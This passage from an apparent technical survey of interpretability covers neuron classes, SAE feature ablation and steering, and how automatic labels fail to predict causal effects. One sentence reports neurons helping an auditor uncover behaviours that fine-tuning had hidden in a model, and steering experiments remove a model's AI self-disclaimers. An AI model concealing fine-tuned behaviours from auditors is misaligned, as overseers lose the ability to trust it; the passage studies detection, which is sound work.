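The activation depends only on $w_{\text{in}}$, so two neurons in the same layer with the same $w_{\text{in}}$ are equally active on every token, even if one has $c = 0.6$ and the other $c = -0.6$. As with the invented features A and B, no label based on activations could distinguish them.

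We can also classify neurons by which tokens their output promotes or suppresses. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) applies the logit lens to neurons in five GPT-2 Medium models and examines the distribution of the resulting token scores. A prediction neuron raises the scores of a coherent set of tokens and leaves most others roughly unchanged, while a suppression neuron lowers the scores of such a set. Both distributions have high kurtosis, meaning that a few extreme scores account for much of the spread, but the skew is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. Partition neurons raise the scores of one part of the vocabulary and lower those of the other.

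According to Gerstner and Schütze, that study observed that suppression neurons seem to activate when a token from their set is plausible but not certain. Prediction neurons for the same tokens could well be active in many of the same places. But these categories cover only about 1 to 5% of neurons.

### Gated neurons

Llama, Gemma, OLMo and most other recent models use a more complicated neuron, which reads two directions and multiplies the results. It adds

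$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Gemma uses a close relative of Swish. Swish is roughly equal to its input for large positive inputs and roughly zero for large negative ones. In between, it dips slightly below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28. People say the gate is open when $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ is positive.

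The earlier calculation now gives

$$p_{\text{after}} = p\,\big(1 + c\,\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\big)$$

When the gate is open, the sign of $c$ still decides whether the neuron enriches or depletes, even when $p$ is negative. A depletion neuron moves $p$ towards zero from either side, unless its effect is strong enough to push $p$ past zero. When the gate is slightly negative, the effects reverse. For a depletion neuron with $c = -0.6$, a gate input of 1 gives a Swish of 0.73, which reduces $p$ by 44%. A gate input of −1 gives −0.27, which increases $p$ by 16%.

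Gerstner and Schütze sort gated neurons into six classes using two cosines and a cutoff of 0.5. The sign of the gate's cosine doesn't matter, because negating both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ flips it without changing what the neuron does.

| Cosine of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ | Gate also aligned with output | Gate not aligned with output |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
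| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

A conditional neuron strengthens or weakens one direction only when its gate detects a different one. For example, it might strengthen "review" only where a verb is likely to come next. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate's direction, and the size and sign of its output depend on $w_{\text{in}}$. An orthogonal output neuron writes along a direction that neither the gate nor $w_{\text{in}}$ detects.

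The term "conditional" may overstate the difference. Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose gate and input directions are nearly perpendicular but still represent the same concept. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron that requires both directions is more selective than one that requires only one of them.

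They classified the neurons of 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In every model, the median cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ was positive in the early-middle layers and negative by the end. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons fell outside the orthogonal class, and more than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. In layers 7 to 11, the share outside the orthogonal class rose to half. Depletion neurons appeared mainly in the last few layers, and some models also had many conditional depletion neurons in the middle-to-late layers.

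The drift towards depletion is real, but it is mostly a shift in the average, and most late neurons in Llama 3.2 3B still count as orthogonal. The cutoff of 0.5 also admits many mixed cases. Two random directions in 3,000 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within 0.06 of zero, so a cosine of 0.5 is not due to chance. But an output vector with that cosine to its input has only a quarter of its squared length along the input. The rest lies in another direction, perhaps that of a related idea, as in Gerstner and Schütze's example of a neuron that detects "Ireland" and writes "Dublin".

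They suggest that early enrichment gathers facts related to the words in the text, and that late depletion removes whatever isn't needed to predict the next token. This is a hypothesis, because they analyzed weights and left ablation for later work. The pattern also doesn't hold in older models such as GPT-2, where what they call depletion neurons appear mostly in earlier layers.

### A neuron that both suppresses and promotes "again"

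Neuron 31.9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B has an output vector that points towards "again" and two input vectors that point away from it. Judged by the cosine between its input and output vectors, it is a depletion neuron. In *GLUScope*, a tool for browsing gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) recorded its activity over 20 million tokens and sorted the results by the signs of the gate and the input.

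In 67.7% of cases the gate was positive and the input negative. The activation is then negative, so the neuron subtracts "again". The strongest examples usually came just before an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later", and the neuron may be preventing the model from writing "again" there by mistake. In another 17.3%, both were negative, which makes the activation positive, so the neuron adds "again". In the strongest of these examples, "again" was often the right next word or a plausible one, as after "once".

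The label this neuron gets depends on which examples the labeller sees. Its largest positive activations occur when both signs are positive, but Gerstner and Schütze could find no pattern in those cases. The top two examples are on "door" and on the end of "volcanoes". The "once again" cases are weaker because Swish can't go far below zero, so a tool that keeps only the largest activations would miss them. GLUScope therefore keeps 16 examples for each combination of signs.

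Such small negative values can matter to a model's performance. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) describes an experiment that reversed the sign of negative activations in 2% of a model's neurons, selected by a statistical measure called Wasserstein distance. Perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 6.50 to 2,277. Zeroing the positive activations of those neurons did less damage. Some of the harm may come from the size of the change, since reversing a value moves it twice as far as zeroing it, but the model clearly depends on those signs.

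SAE features with a ReLU can't have negative activations, though the effect of a single feature can still reverse from one context to another.

### Reading the two signs separately

Researchers who returned to neurons in late 2026 mostly treat the two signs as separate things to explain, which is why Cammarata counts "poles". The audit of Qwen3-32B found one main job for about 90% of poles and two related jobs for about 7%, while 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In smaller samples of strong activations that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% did not look like an arbitrary mixture.

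These figures describe individual poles, not whole neurons. If a neuron promotes "again" at one pole and suppresses it at the other, both poles could count as clean. The share of clean poles could therefore be high however much a neuron's two poles conflict, and Cammarata's estimate doesn't measure that conflict.

The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why a neuron's description has to include its sign. According to Shone and Dunlap, its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds its output vector in reverse. Applying the logit lens to the stored vector would therefore show the direction the neuron subtracts, with "John" at the wrong end of the token list. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons' output vectors keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. If that holds generally, we can compare the signs of neurons in different layers and be fairly confident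 that opposite vectors have opposite effects.

In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them as well as by what they output, then used the neurons' output vectors to steer several open models. This worked about as well as trained steering methods. The same neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

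Tigges and colleagues give another reason to treat a neuron's highest and lowest activations separately. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a neuron's influence on later computation comes mostly from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. A label based only on the highest activations would leave out the influence of the lowest.

How well this applies to other models is uncertain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models must keep for prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%, the increase Tigges and colleagues accepted when they kept 7.8% of neurons. The Gemma 3 models needed between 21.5%, for the largest, and 37.9%, for the smallest. The share falls as models grow, but the number of neurons needed rises, and the largest Gemma 3 needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. That leaves many more neurons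 whose weaker effects could add up or cancel.

### Would automatic labels tell them apart?

These studies establish that units can have opposed effects. The evidence for the attention heads comes from interventions, and the evidence for enrichment and depletion neurons comes from weights and examples. Most of the studies didn't compare automatic labels, so we can't tell from them how often two opposed units share one. Wang and colleagues named the negative name movers after measuring what they do, and Gerstner and Schütze interpreted their neurons by hand. Shone and Dunlap did examine an automatic label, that of the "John" neuron, but it left out the concept altogether.

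The calculation for simple neurons shows that a perfect conflict is possible, but there is reason to expect few such pairs within a layer. Two neurons with identical inputs and exactly opposite outputs would always cancel, so keeping both would not improve the model's predictions. Opposed units are more useful if they act at different points in the network or under different conditions. For example, head 11.10 comes after the name movers and responds to their predictions, and the "again" neuron changes sign with its gate.

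A good enough description of the inputs might therefore distinguish many opposed units. For head 10.7, the description would have to be "a word that the model is about to repeat", which a labeller can't see in the text alone because it depends on what the earlier layers have predicted. Cammarata mentions a milder version of the problem. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions when the labelling tool looked only at the preceding words, but it was often active when "boat" was about to come next.

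A partial count for neurons would take little compute, because it needs only the weights. Within each layer, one could look for pairs whose input and gate vectors nearly match and whose output vectors point in nearly opposite directions, then check whether their published labels agree. Pairs in different layers would also need ablation, since the later neuron may be responding to the earlier one's output.

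## How one feature's effect changes with context and strength

A single SAE feature can have opposite effects in different texts, much as the "again" neuron does. Its effect can also change with steering strength. One label may therefore cover several causal roles, and whether two features with the same label have different effects may depend on which texts and strengths we test.

### Why the same ablation has different effects

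Ablating an SAE feature always subtracts the same direction, but the response of the later layers depends on the rest of the text. For a small change, we can estimate the result from the slope of the output. Let $F(h)$ be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer, $z$ the feature's activation and $d$ its decoder row. Then ablation changes the output by roughly

$$\Delta F \approx -z\; d \cdot \nabla F(h)$$

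The gradient $\nabla F(h)$ measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each direction. Both $z$ and the gradient vary from text to text, so the feature's effect can grow, shrink or change sign even though $d$ stays the same.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested this estimate in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked features by a statistical measure of how each feature's activity varies with the model's answers. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first ablation changed the activations four times as much. The gradient closely predicted both results.

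Across four pairs of models and SAEs, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect for 91 to 97% of single-feature ablations that had any effect. A linear fit between a feature's activity and the output did so for only 17 to 35%, which is worse than guessing. This is probably in part because the fit used only the last position in the prompt, so it predicted no change for features that weren't active there.

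Guo and colleagues also prove that records of activity and output can't in general determine the size or sign of an intervention's effect. An intervention may move the activations in a direction that they never vary along on ordinary texts, so records from those texts carry no information about the result.

### Mapping the effects of one feature

The effect vector defined earlier averages a feature's effects over many contexts. Hoang and colleagues developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), a four-step method, to examine the effects before averaging them.

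1. Collect up to 64 contexts in which the feature is active.
2. Ablate the feature in each context $c_i$ and record the change in every logit, $\Delta_i$.
3. Divide each change by its length, $v_i = \Delta_i / \lVert \Delta_i \rVert$, so that only its direction remains.
4. Compare the directions with a list of patterns, starting with the simplest, and keep the first one that fits.

The simplest pattern is a single shared direction. To test for it, Hoang and colleagues average the cosine over all pairs of the $n$ contexts:

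$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

If every ablation moves the logits in the same direction, $C$ is 1. A feature needs at least 0.80 to pass.

A feature's effects can follow a simple pattern even when its score is low. Suppose that ablating a feature moves the logits one way in two contexts and exactly the opposite way in two others. Two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of −1, so $C = -1/3$, yet all four effects lie on one line. The second test therefore fits a line to the effects. At least 80% of their total squared length must lie along this line, and at least 15% of the contexts must have effects pointing each way along it. A feature that passes this test supports a set of tokens in some contexts and suppresses the same set in others.

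The remaining tests are looser. The effects might form two to four separate clusters, or fit mostly within a subspace of two, three, four or eight dimensions. They might also share an average direction and differ from it in only a few ways. If none of these patterns fits, the effects may count as diffuse, meaning spread over many dimensions. Features that also fail the criteria for diffuse effects remain undefined.

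### Value-like and pointer-like features

Hoang and colleagues expected two kinds of feature to behave differently. A value-like feature carries the same information wherever it is active, as a feature for Paris might. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the text supplies. They borrow "pointer" from programming, where a pointer holds a value's location instead of the value itself.

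Copying is the clearest example of a feature's effect changing with context. In one task, a string of random words appears twice, and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time. A copying feature should make "apple" more likely if that word was "apple", and "car" more likely if it was "car".

Suppose that a feature copies an earlier word, which is "apple" in one context and "car" in another, and that ablating it lowers the correct word's logit by 2 and changes nothing else. The effects on the "apple" and "car" logits are then (−2, 0) in the first context and (0, −2) in the second, so their cosine similarity is 0. The average effect is (−1, −1), which wrongly suggests that the feature weakly supports both words at once. "Copies the earlier word" accurately describes the feature's role, but a list of promoted tokens couldn't express it.

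To find pointer-like features, Hoang and colleagues used the copying task and three others. In one, the model must produce the word that a prompt has paired with certain trigger words. Another uses made-up rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin". The third is translation, which they treat as a mixed case because it also requires knowledge of vocabulary. They kept features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples, and on at least 90% of the queries in nearly all of its prompt families.

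These features affect the model's answers. For the made-up rules, ablating all 20 features selected from one SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 17.9%. Ablating sets of 20 other features with similar activity left accuracy at 92.1% on average.

The value-like features came from a task about which country a city is in. A learned mask selected features that would let the experimenters replace one city's country with another's without changing other facts, such as the city's language. The table combines results from three types of SAE, all for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It leaves out 8,750 value-like features that had too few usable contexts.

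| Pattern of effects | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 3 | 25 |
| One axis, both signs | 0 | 14 |
| Several clusters | 0 | 12 |
| Mostly a few dimensions | 3 | 2,032 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 2,589 |
| Undefined | 159 | 5,960 |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

FEGA assigned a pattern to 80 of the 239 pointer-like features, and 74 of those were diffuse, as we would expect if their targets change with the prompt. The value-like features more often had some structure. Excluding the undefined ones, 55% were diffuse and 43% kept mostly to a few dimensions, but only 25 of the 10,632 acted in one fixed direction. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a "France" feature might raise "Japan" in one prompt and shift the model towards "Spanish" in another.

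The evidence comes from one layer of one two-billion-parameter model, and more than half of the features in each group were undefined. The 239 pointer-like features include repeats, because the same feature could qualify for several tasks. The value-like group is probably loose. In one SAE, the mask selected 12,900 features, a fifth of the dictionary, and many of these may have little to do with countries.

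The method could make effects look more or less orderly than they are. Dividing each effect by its length gives a tiny effect as much weight as a large one, so some of the diffuse patterns may be mostly noise. But eight effects always fit into eight dimensions, so a feature with eight usable contexts can pass the subspace test even if its effects have nothing in common. Pointer-like features were active in nearly every prompt for their task and probably had more contexts, which could explain part of the difference between the groups.

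The cutoff for a single direction is also strict. A feature with an average cosine of 0.75 would fail, though it might still be predictable enough for steering. Changing the cutoffs would change the exact counts, but fixed directions would become common only with a much lower cutoff, because most of these features are diffuse or undefined.

### How strength can reverse an effect

An experimenter who steers a feature has to choose a strength, and the choice can determine whether a word becomes more or less likely.

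Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, show this in a simplified model where steering with strength $\alpha$ adds $\alpha M(z)$ to the logit of each token $z$. The token's probability is then

$$p_z(\alpha) = \frac{p_z(0)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_y p_y(0)\, e^{\alpha M(y)}}, \qquad \frac{dp_z}{d\alpha} = p_z(\alpha)\,\big(M(z) - \bar{M}(\alpha)\big)$$

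where $\bar{M}(\alpha)$ is the average of $M$ over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token's probability rises only while its own $M$ is above this average. As steering gets stronger, probability moves to the tokens with the highest $M$ and the average rises, so most tokens eventually fall below it.

For example, suppose that a direction has $M = 2$ for "hide", $M = 1$ for "conceal" and $M = 0$ for everything else.

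| Strength | "conceal" | "hide" | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| 2 | 34% | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 29% | 58% | 13% |
| 5 | 6% | 93% | 0.4% |

At a strength of 2, steering more than triples the probability of "conceal". At a strength of 5, "conceal" is less likely than it was without steering, even though its logit has risen by 5. Two researchers who each tested only one of these strengths could reach opposite conclusions about whether the direction makes "conceal" more likely.

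Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in experiments on eleven language models. Their theory also implies that the peak comes at different strengths in different contexts, so no single strength suits every prompt equally well. In real models, a large change can also alter what later layers compute.

### The steering grid

Researchers often check a label by steering one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this covers only one cell of a larger grid. The columns are steering strengths, and the rows are the things being steered: one feature, several features together, or a random direction. They scale each feature's decoder row to length 1, multiply it by a coefficient $c$ and add the result at every token, including those in the prompt.

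Their clearest case is a feature in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B whose label describes disclaimers about being an AI and comparisons to humans. They steered it on three prompts, including "What's a question that fascinates you?", and collected 36 completions at each strength. In the table, diversity is the share of distinct words in a completion, relative to unsteered text.

| Coefficient | Disclaimer | "We" voice | Diversity |
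|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 2.8% | 100% | 0.36 |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% | 0.98 |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% | 1 |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% | 0.89 |
| +400 | 55.6% | 0% | 0.51 |

At a strength of −200, the share of completions written as "we" rises from 5.6% to 100%, with examples such as "We could say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'". The text stays about as varied as before. We would not expect the shift to "we" from the feature's label. At −400 and +400 the text becomes repetitive, so we can learn little about the feature from those results.

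Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the two voices as different regimes of one direction. The change is incomplete, because 61% of the completions at a coefficient of −200 use "we" and still contain a disclaimer. The feature's own activation is never negative, so the feature may never produce a "we" voice in ordinary use.

In their Qwen3-1.7B example, the coefficient is positive but the problem is worse. Without steering, 87.5% of completions contained disclaimers. Steering the feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer" at +500 reduced that to 34.4%, and the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. Common checks for broken text, which detect very short outputs or words repeated back to back, flagged none of these completions, but many repeated whole phrases about pondering and self-examination. Only 12 of 96 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, so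 in most cases the model didn't replace the disclaimers with a coherent second voice.

To look for more examples, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered 50 Qwen features at five strengths and generated 12,000 completions. The rule they had set in advance for a clean switch flagged one feature, but its steered output was words and punctuation repeated in a pattern that the checks had missed. A second search, for large changes in which nouns the model used, found ten candidates, but reviewers rejected them all as broken text.

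This doesn't show that clean switches are rare. The rule would also have missed the Qwen disclaimer feature, partly because it required the steered text to be fairly predictable to the unsteered model. That requirement favoured repetitive text over real changes of voice, which are harder to predict. Qwen's text was also already repetitive at the strengths that changed its voice. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not run the search on Gemma or Llama, where steered text stayed varied at useful strengths, and they do not estimate how common switches are.

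### Features that are safe to suppress only one at a time

The effect of suppressing a feature can also depend on which other features are suppressed. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three Qwen features labelled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers, and wonder about the cosmos. With a coefficient of −500 on any one of them, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup or explain how to change a tyre. With −500 on any two, most recipes and tyre instructions stayed readable, but an explanation of how a car engine works broke down every time. With −500 on all three, some recipes kept their layout but had invented codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of the details. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the features are jointly necessary, meaning that the model can do without any one of them but not all three.

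The obvious objection is that steering three features pushes harder than steering one. The length of the sum of the three unit vectors depends on their cosines:

$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

A coefficient of −500 on all three is a push of about 955, almost twice the push on one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore compared it with other pushes that changed the residual stream's size and direction by similar amounts, and counted completions with these invented codes.

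| What they suppressed | Completions with invented codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together, at −500 | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone, at −1000 | 1 of 90 |
| Five other sets of three features, at −500 | 0 of 360 |
| 50 random directions, at −1000 | 6 of 2,400 |

The invented codes are therefore more common with this set of features than with a random push of similar size. The difference from the philosophy feature alone is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Some of the other sets more often caused a different problem, with up to 54% of completions failing the ordinary checks for broken text.

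The evidence from other models is mixed. In Gemma, adding three features together at +200 broke 58% of the recipes and other practical answers, compared with 1.7% for random pushes of the same size and none for one feature at +200. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing three features at −10 broke 21% of such answers, while suppressing one at −10 broke none. But suppressing one feature at −17.9, which matches the size of the joint push, broke 12.5%, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. Much of the apparent joint effect in Llama may therefore be due to the stronger push.

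Suppressing a feature's direction can also do more than remove the feature. The philosophy feature's average activation was only about 12 higher in introspective answers than in recipes and similar texts. Unless its decoder row is very long, subtracting 500 at every token goes far beyond setting it to zero. The experimenters picked these features because they were more active on introspective answers than on recipes, so ablating them might barely affect a recipe. Ablating them together at their ordinary activations, as in the earlier case of a feature and its backup, would better test whether the model depends on them.

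### Steering that works backwards on some inputs

Even at a fixed strength, steering can have the opposite of its intended effect on some prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* for steering vectors, which are directions computed by averaging the difference between activations on two sets of texts. Steering vectors are not SAE features, but researchers add both to the residual stream in the same way.

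Their test used questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour they wanted to promote. They measured how far that answer's logit exceeded the other's at seven vector strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the prompt's steerability. A negative slope, which they call anti-steerability, means that increasing the vector's strength shifts the model towards the other answer on that prompt.

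Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Every behaviour had some prompts with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half of the prompts had them. The average slope can hide these prompts. A vector with a slope of 3 on 60% of prompts and −1 on the other 40% has an average slope of 1.4, which looks like a success.

Part of the variation came from the question format. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was "B" rather than "A", or "Yes" rather than "No", even though the training examples were balanced. A vector labeled "corrigible" might therefore partly represent a preference for a letter. But in many datasets most of the variation remained unexplained.

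Later work found the same problem with other training prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compares vectors from seven types of prompt, all of which moved the average in the intended direction but moved 29 to 43% of individual samples in the opposite one. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors were more reliable when the activation differences used to build them pointed in similar directions. This comparison resembles FEGA's first test, but uses activations instead of effects. Braun attributes the unreliability to behaviours that a single direction approximates poorly.

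In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths had little effect on about a quarter of prompts. Raising the multiplier to 8 almost always changed the logits, but often made the text incoherent or off topic.

Adding a direction can also have the opposite of its intended effect on the average prompt. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) studied vectors for individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. Some of these vectors detected a concept well, but adding them made the model express it less, and subtracting them made the model express it more. Adding such a vector made later heads that also detect the concept respond as they do when it is absent. Torop and colleagues used this response to decide which vectors to reverse, and improved the results of a standard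 steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

Reversing a vector's sign fixes it if it consistently works backwards. But if it works backwards on 40% of prompts, reversing it makes it fail on the other 60%.

The same kind of average can mislead us about SAE features. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a feature that seemed important for the sentences about Mary and John but was involved only when the names came in one of the two orders. The note recommends reporting the variance of an effect along with its mean.

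### Comparing features in the same contexts and at the same strengths

To test whether two features with the same label have different causal roles, it is best to compare them on texts where both are active. But this isn't enough if we average each feature's effects before comparing them.

Imagine that feature A supports the correct word in the copying task, while feature G supports "car" when the answer is "apple" and "apple" when the answer is "car". Over both contexts, each has an average effect of (−1, −1), so their effect vectors are identical. Yet in each context they affect different words. A better measure averages the similarity over the set $C$ of contexts where both features are active:

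$$s(A,G) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \cos\big(\Delta_A(c),\, \Delta_G(c)\big)$$

Here $s(A,G) = 0$, while two true copying features would score 1. The spread of the cosines matters too, because two features that agree in half the contexts and oppose each other in the rest could also average 0.

Steering strength can also make identical features look different. If we steered Gemma's disclaimer feature at −200 and an exact copy of it at +200, we would find a "we" voice in every completion from one and none from the other. Even equal coefficients can differ greatly in their relative size. A coefficient of 200 is about a quarter of the typical length of the residual stream at the layer tested in Gemma, but nearly six times the length at the layer tested in Llama. We should therefore compare features at several strengths, match those strengths relative to the length of the residual stream,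 and leave out any at which the text breaks down. We should compare ablations separately, because ablation shows what each feature contributes at its ordinary activation.

It would also help to compare each feature with itself. We can split feature A's contexts into two random halves, calculate an effect vector for each half, and take the cosine between the two vectors. If that cosine is 0.3, then a cosine of 0.3 between the effect vectors of A and another "secrecy" feature is no evidence that their roles differ.

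## How often labels fail to predict effects, and how far better labels help

No published study seems to have counted how often units with the same label play different causal roles. Researchers have instead tested whether a label predicts a unit's effects, mostly one unit at a time.

Those tests are relevant because two features with the same label can diverge only if the label is wrong or too vague about at least one of them. Suppose "secrecy" correctly predicts the effects of 80% of the features that carry it, and the errors are independent. The label is then right about both features in $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of pairs, so at most 36% of pairs can diverge. The true rate could be lower, because two features can differ from their label in the same way. If the label is right about only 30% of features, the limit rises to 91%, which barely narrows the range of possible rates.

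### Steering eight coffee features

The closest thing to a direct count comes from *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt steered the three features in Llama 3.1 8B labelled "references to coffee", using the prompt "My favorite drink is". Without steering, the model completed the prompt with "a margarita".

| Steering coefficient | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
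|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Margarita, then coffee drinks | Margarita | Margarita |
| 5 | Broken text repeating "coffee" | Coffee | Margarita |
| 10 | Broken text | Coffee | Coffee |
| 30 | Broken text | Broken text | Coffee |

At a coefficient of 5, no two of these features have the same effect. But all three push the model towards coffee at some coefficient, so on this prompt they differ more in strength than in target. The difference in strength may come partly from the method, since the same coefficient can be a large change to the residual stream in one layer and a small one in another. The funeral prompt is better evidence of a different target, because there the layer 29 feature affected "coffin".

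Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt also steered the five coffee features in layer 18, whose labels are similar but not identical. Their results allow a rough count of how many pairs differ in effect, meaning that only one of the two features makes the model name coffee as its favourite drink. Of the ten possible pairs, none differ at a steering coefficient of 1, six (60%) differ at 2, and four (40%) differ at 5. The divergence rate therefore depends on the coefficient, which has nothing to do with the labels.

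The feature responsible for all four differences at a coefficient of 5 has the label "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". Steering it made the model choose cold water at 5, and wine and beer at 10. The feature is active on words that follow "cup of" or "drank", even "poison", but not on "coffee" alone. A label like "things people drink" would fit both its inputs and its effects, so this looks like a bad label rather than the harder case where no single label fits both.

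Other features gave mixed results. Steering one for "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" made the model continue a cheerful opening in a sad tone, as the label predicts. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a steering coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and stronger steering never produced a pigeon.

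These examples are hand-picked, and the paper's tables give only one continuation for each setting. They show that failures are easy to find, which matters if someone plans to rely on every label, but we can't use them to estimate how common failures are.

### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL

Larger tests began with the neuron labels that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL. For *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8 on simulation, the top 0.6% of labels.

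Huang and colleagues first checked the labels against the neurons' inputs. They had GPT-3.5 list words or phrases that each label covers and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated each neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered those strings. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the strings its label covered, and the label covered 50% of the strings that activated the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

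Inaccurate labels can get high simulation scores because the scoring used only ten passages for each neuron, five with its strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001", so half of the label is wrong. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the five random passages have about a 0.5% chance of revealing the mistake.

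Huang and colleagues then tested effects by swapping activations between prompts. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If some neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The tests covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which appear in about 27% of the labels. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by how well GPT-4's labels matched it, swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, and counted how often the answer changed as expected.

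On most tasks, neurons with the right labels did no better than neurons picked at random. Only the labels for numbers beat chance. This resembles the worst case for a divergence rate, in which a shared label doesn't help predict whether two units share a role. Huang and colleagues anticipated that neurons with the same vague label might have different functions, so they used two tasks for each concept where they could. One neuron labelled "numerical values" might detect a number, while another in a later layer compares two numbers. They did not check how often this happens.

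The comparison method did much better, even though it also relied on activity. It ranked neurons by how closely their activations on the test inputs tracked the concept. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in this ranking accounted for 80% of the effect of all the neurons together. So what activated a neuron did help to predict its effects, but the written labels had lost that information.

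The study is from 2023 and concerns individual neurons in an old model. No single neuron changed the model's answers in any of the tasks, so the method couldn't have confirmed even a correct label for one neuron. Newer work has better labels and mostly uses SAE features, which are easier to steer.

### Choosing the steered text that fits a label

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested labels for thousands of features by steering. They amplified one feature while the model continued open prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two other features chosen at random. They then gave GPT-4o mini the first feature's label and all three sets of text, and had it pick the set that fitted the label, a task where guessing would be right a third of the time.

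Each set had 12 short continuations, from three prompts at four steering strengths. Gur-Arieh and colleagues matched the strengths by how much they changed the model's next-token probabilities, so the judge couldn't just pick the most disturbed text. Their sample included 4,160 SAE features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B.

For features from Gemma's residual stream, ordinary activation-based labels led the judge to the right text 49.2% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. To see how weak this is, suppose that the judge recognises the effects of a share $q$ of features from their labels and guesses for the rest. Then

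$$q + \frac{1-q}{3} = 0.492 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.24$$

By this estimate, the label identifies the effects of about a quarter of features. If those features were spread evenly among shared labels, the label would be right about both features in only 6% of same-label pairs. Up to 94% of pairs could then differ in their effects, so the estimate barely constrains the actual rate.

Some of the failures in the other three-quarters have causes other than poor labels. Steering may not produce any recognisable theme, especially for features that work through attention, and the judge makes mistakes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the test as fairly noisy. Features that read from and write to MLP layers scored lower still, perhaps because each MLP makes only a small change to the residual stream.

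The test is also easier because its two wrong answers come from random features. The label "secrecy" may have to distinguish a secrecy feature from, say, features for cooking and football, but never from another secrecy feature.

### Comparing 90 SAEs

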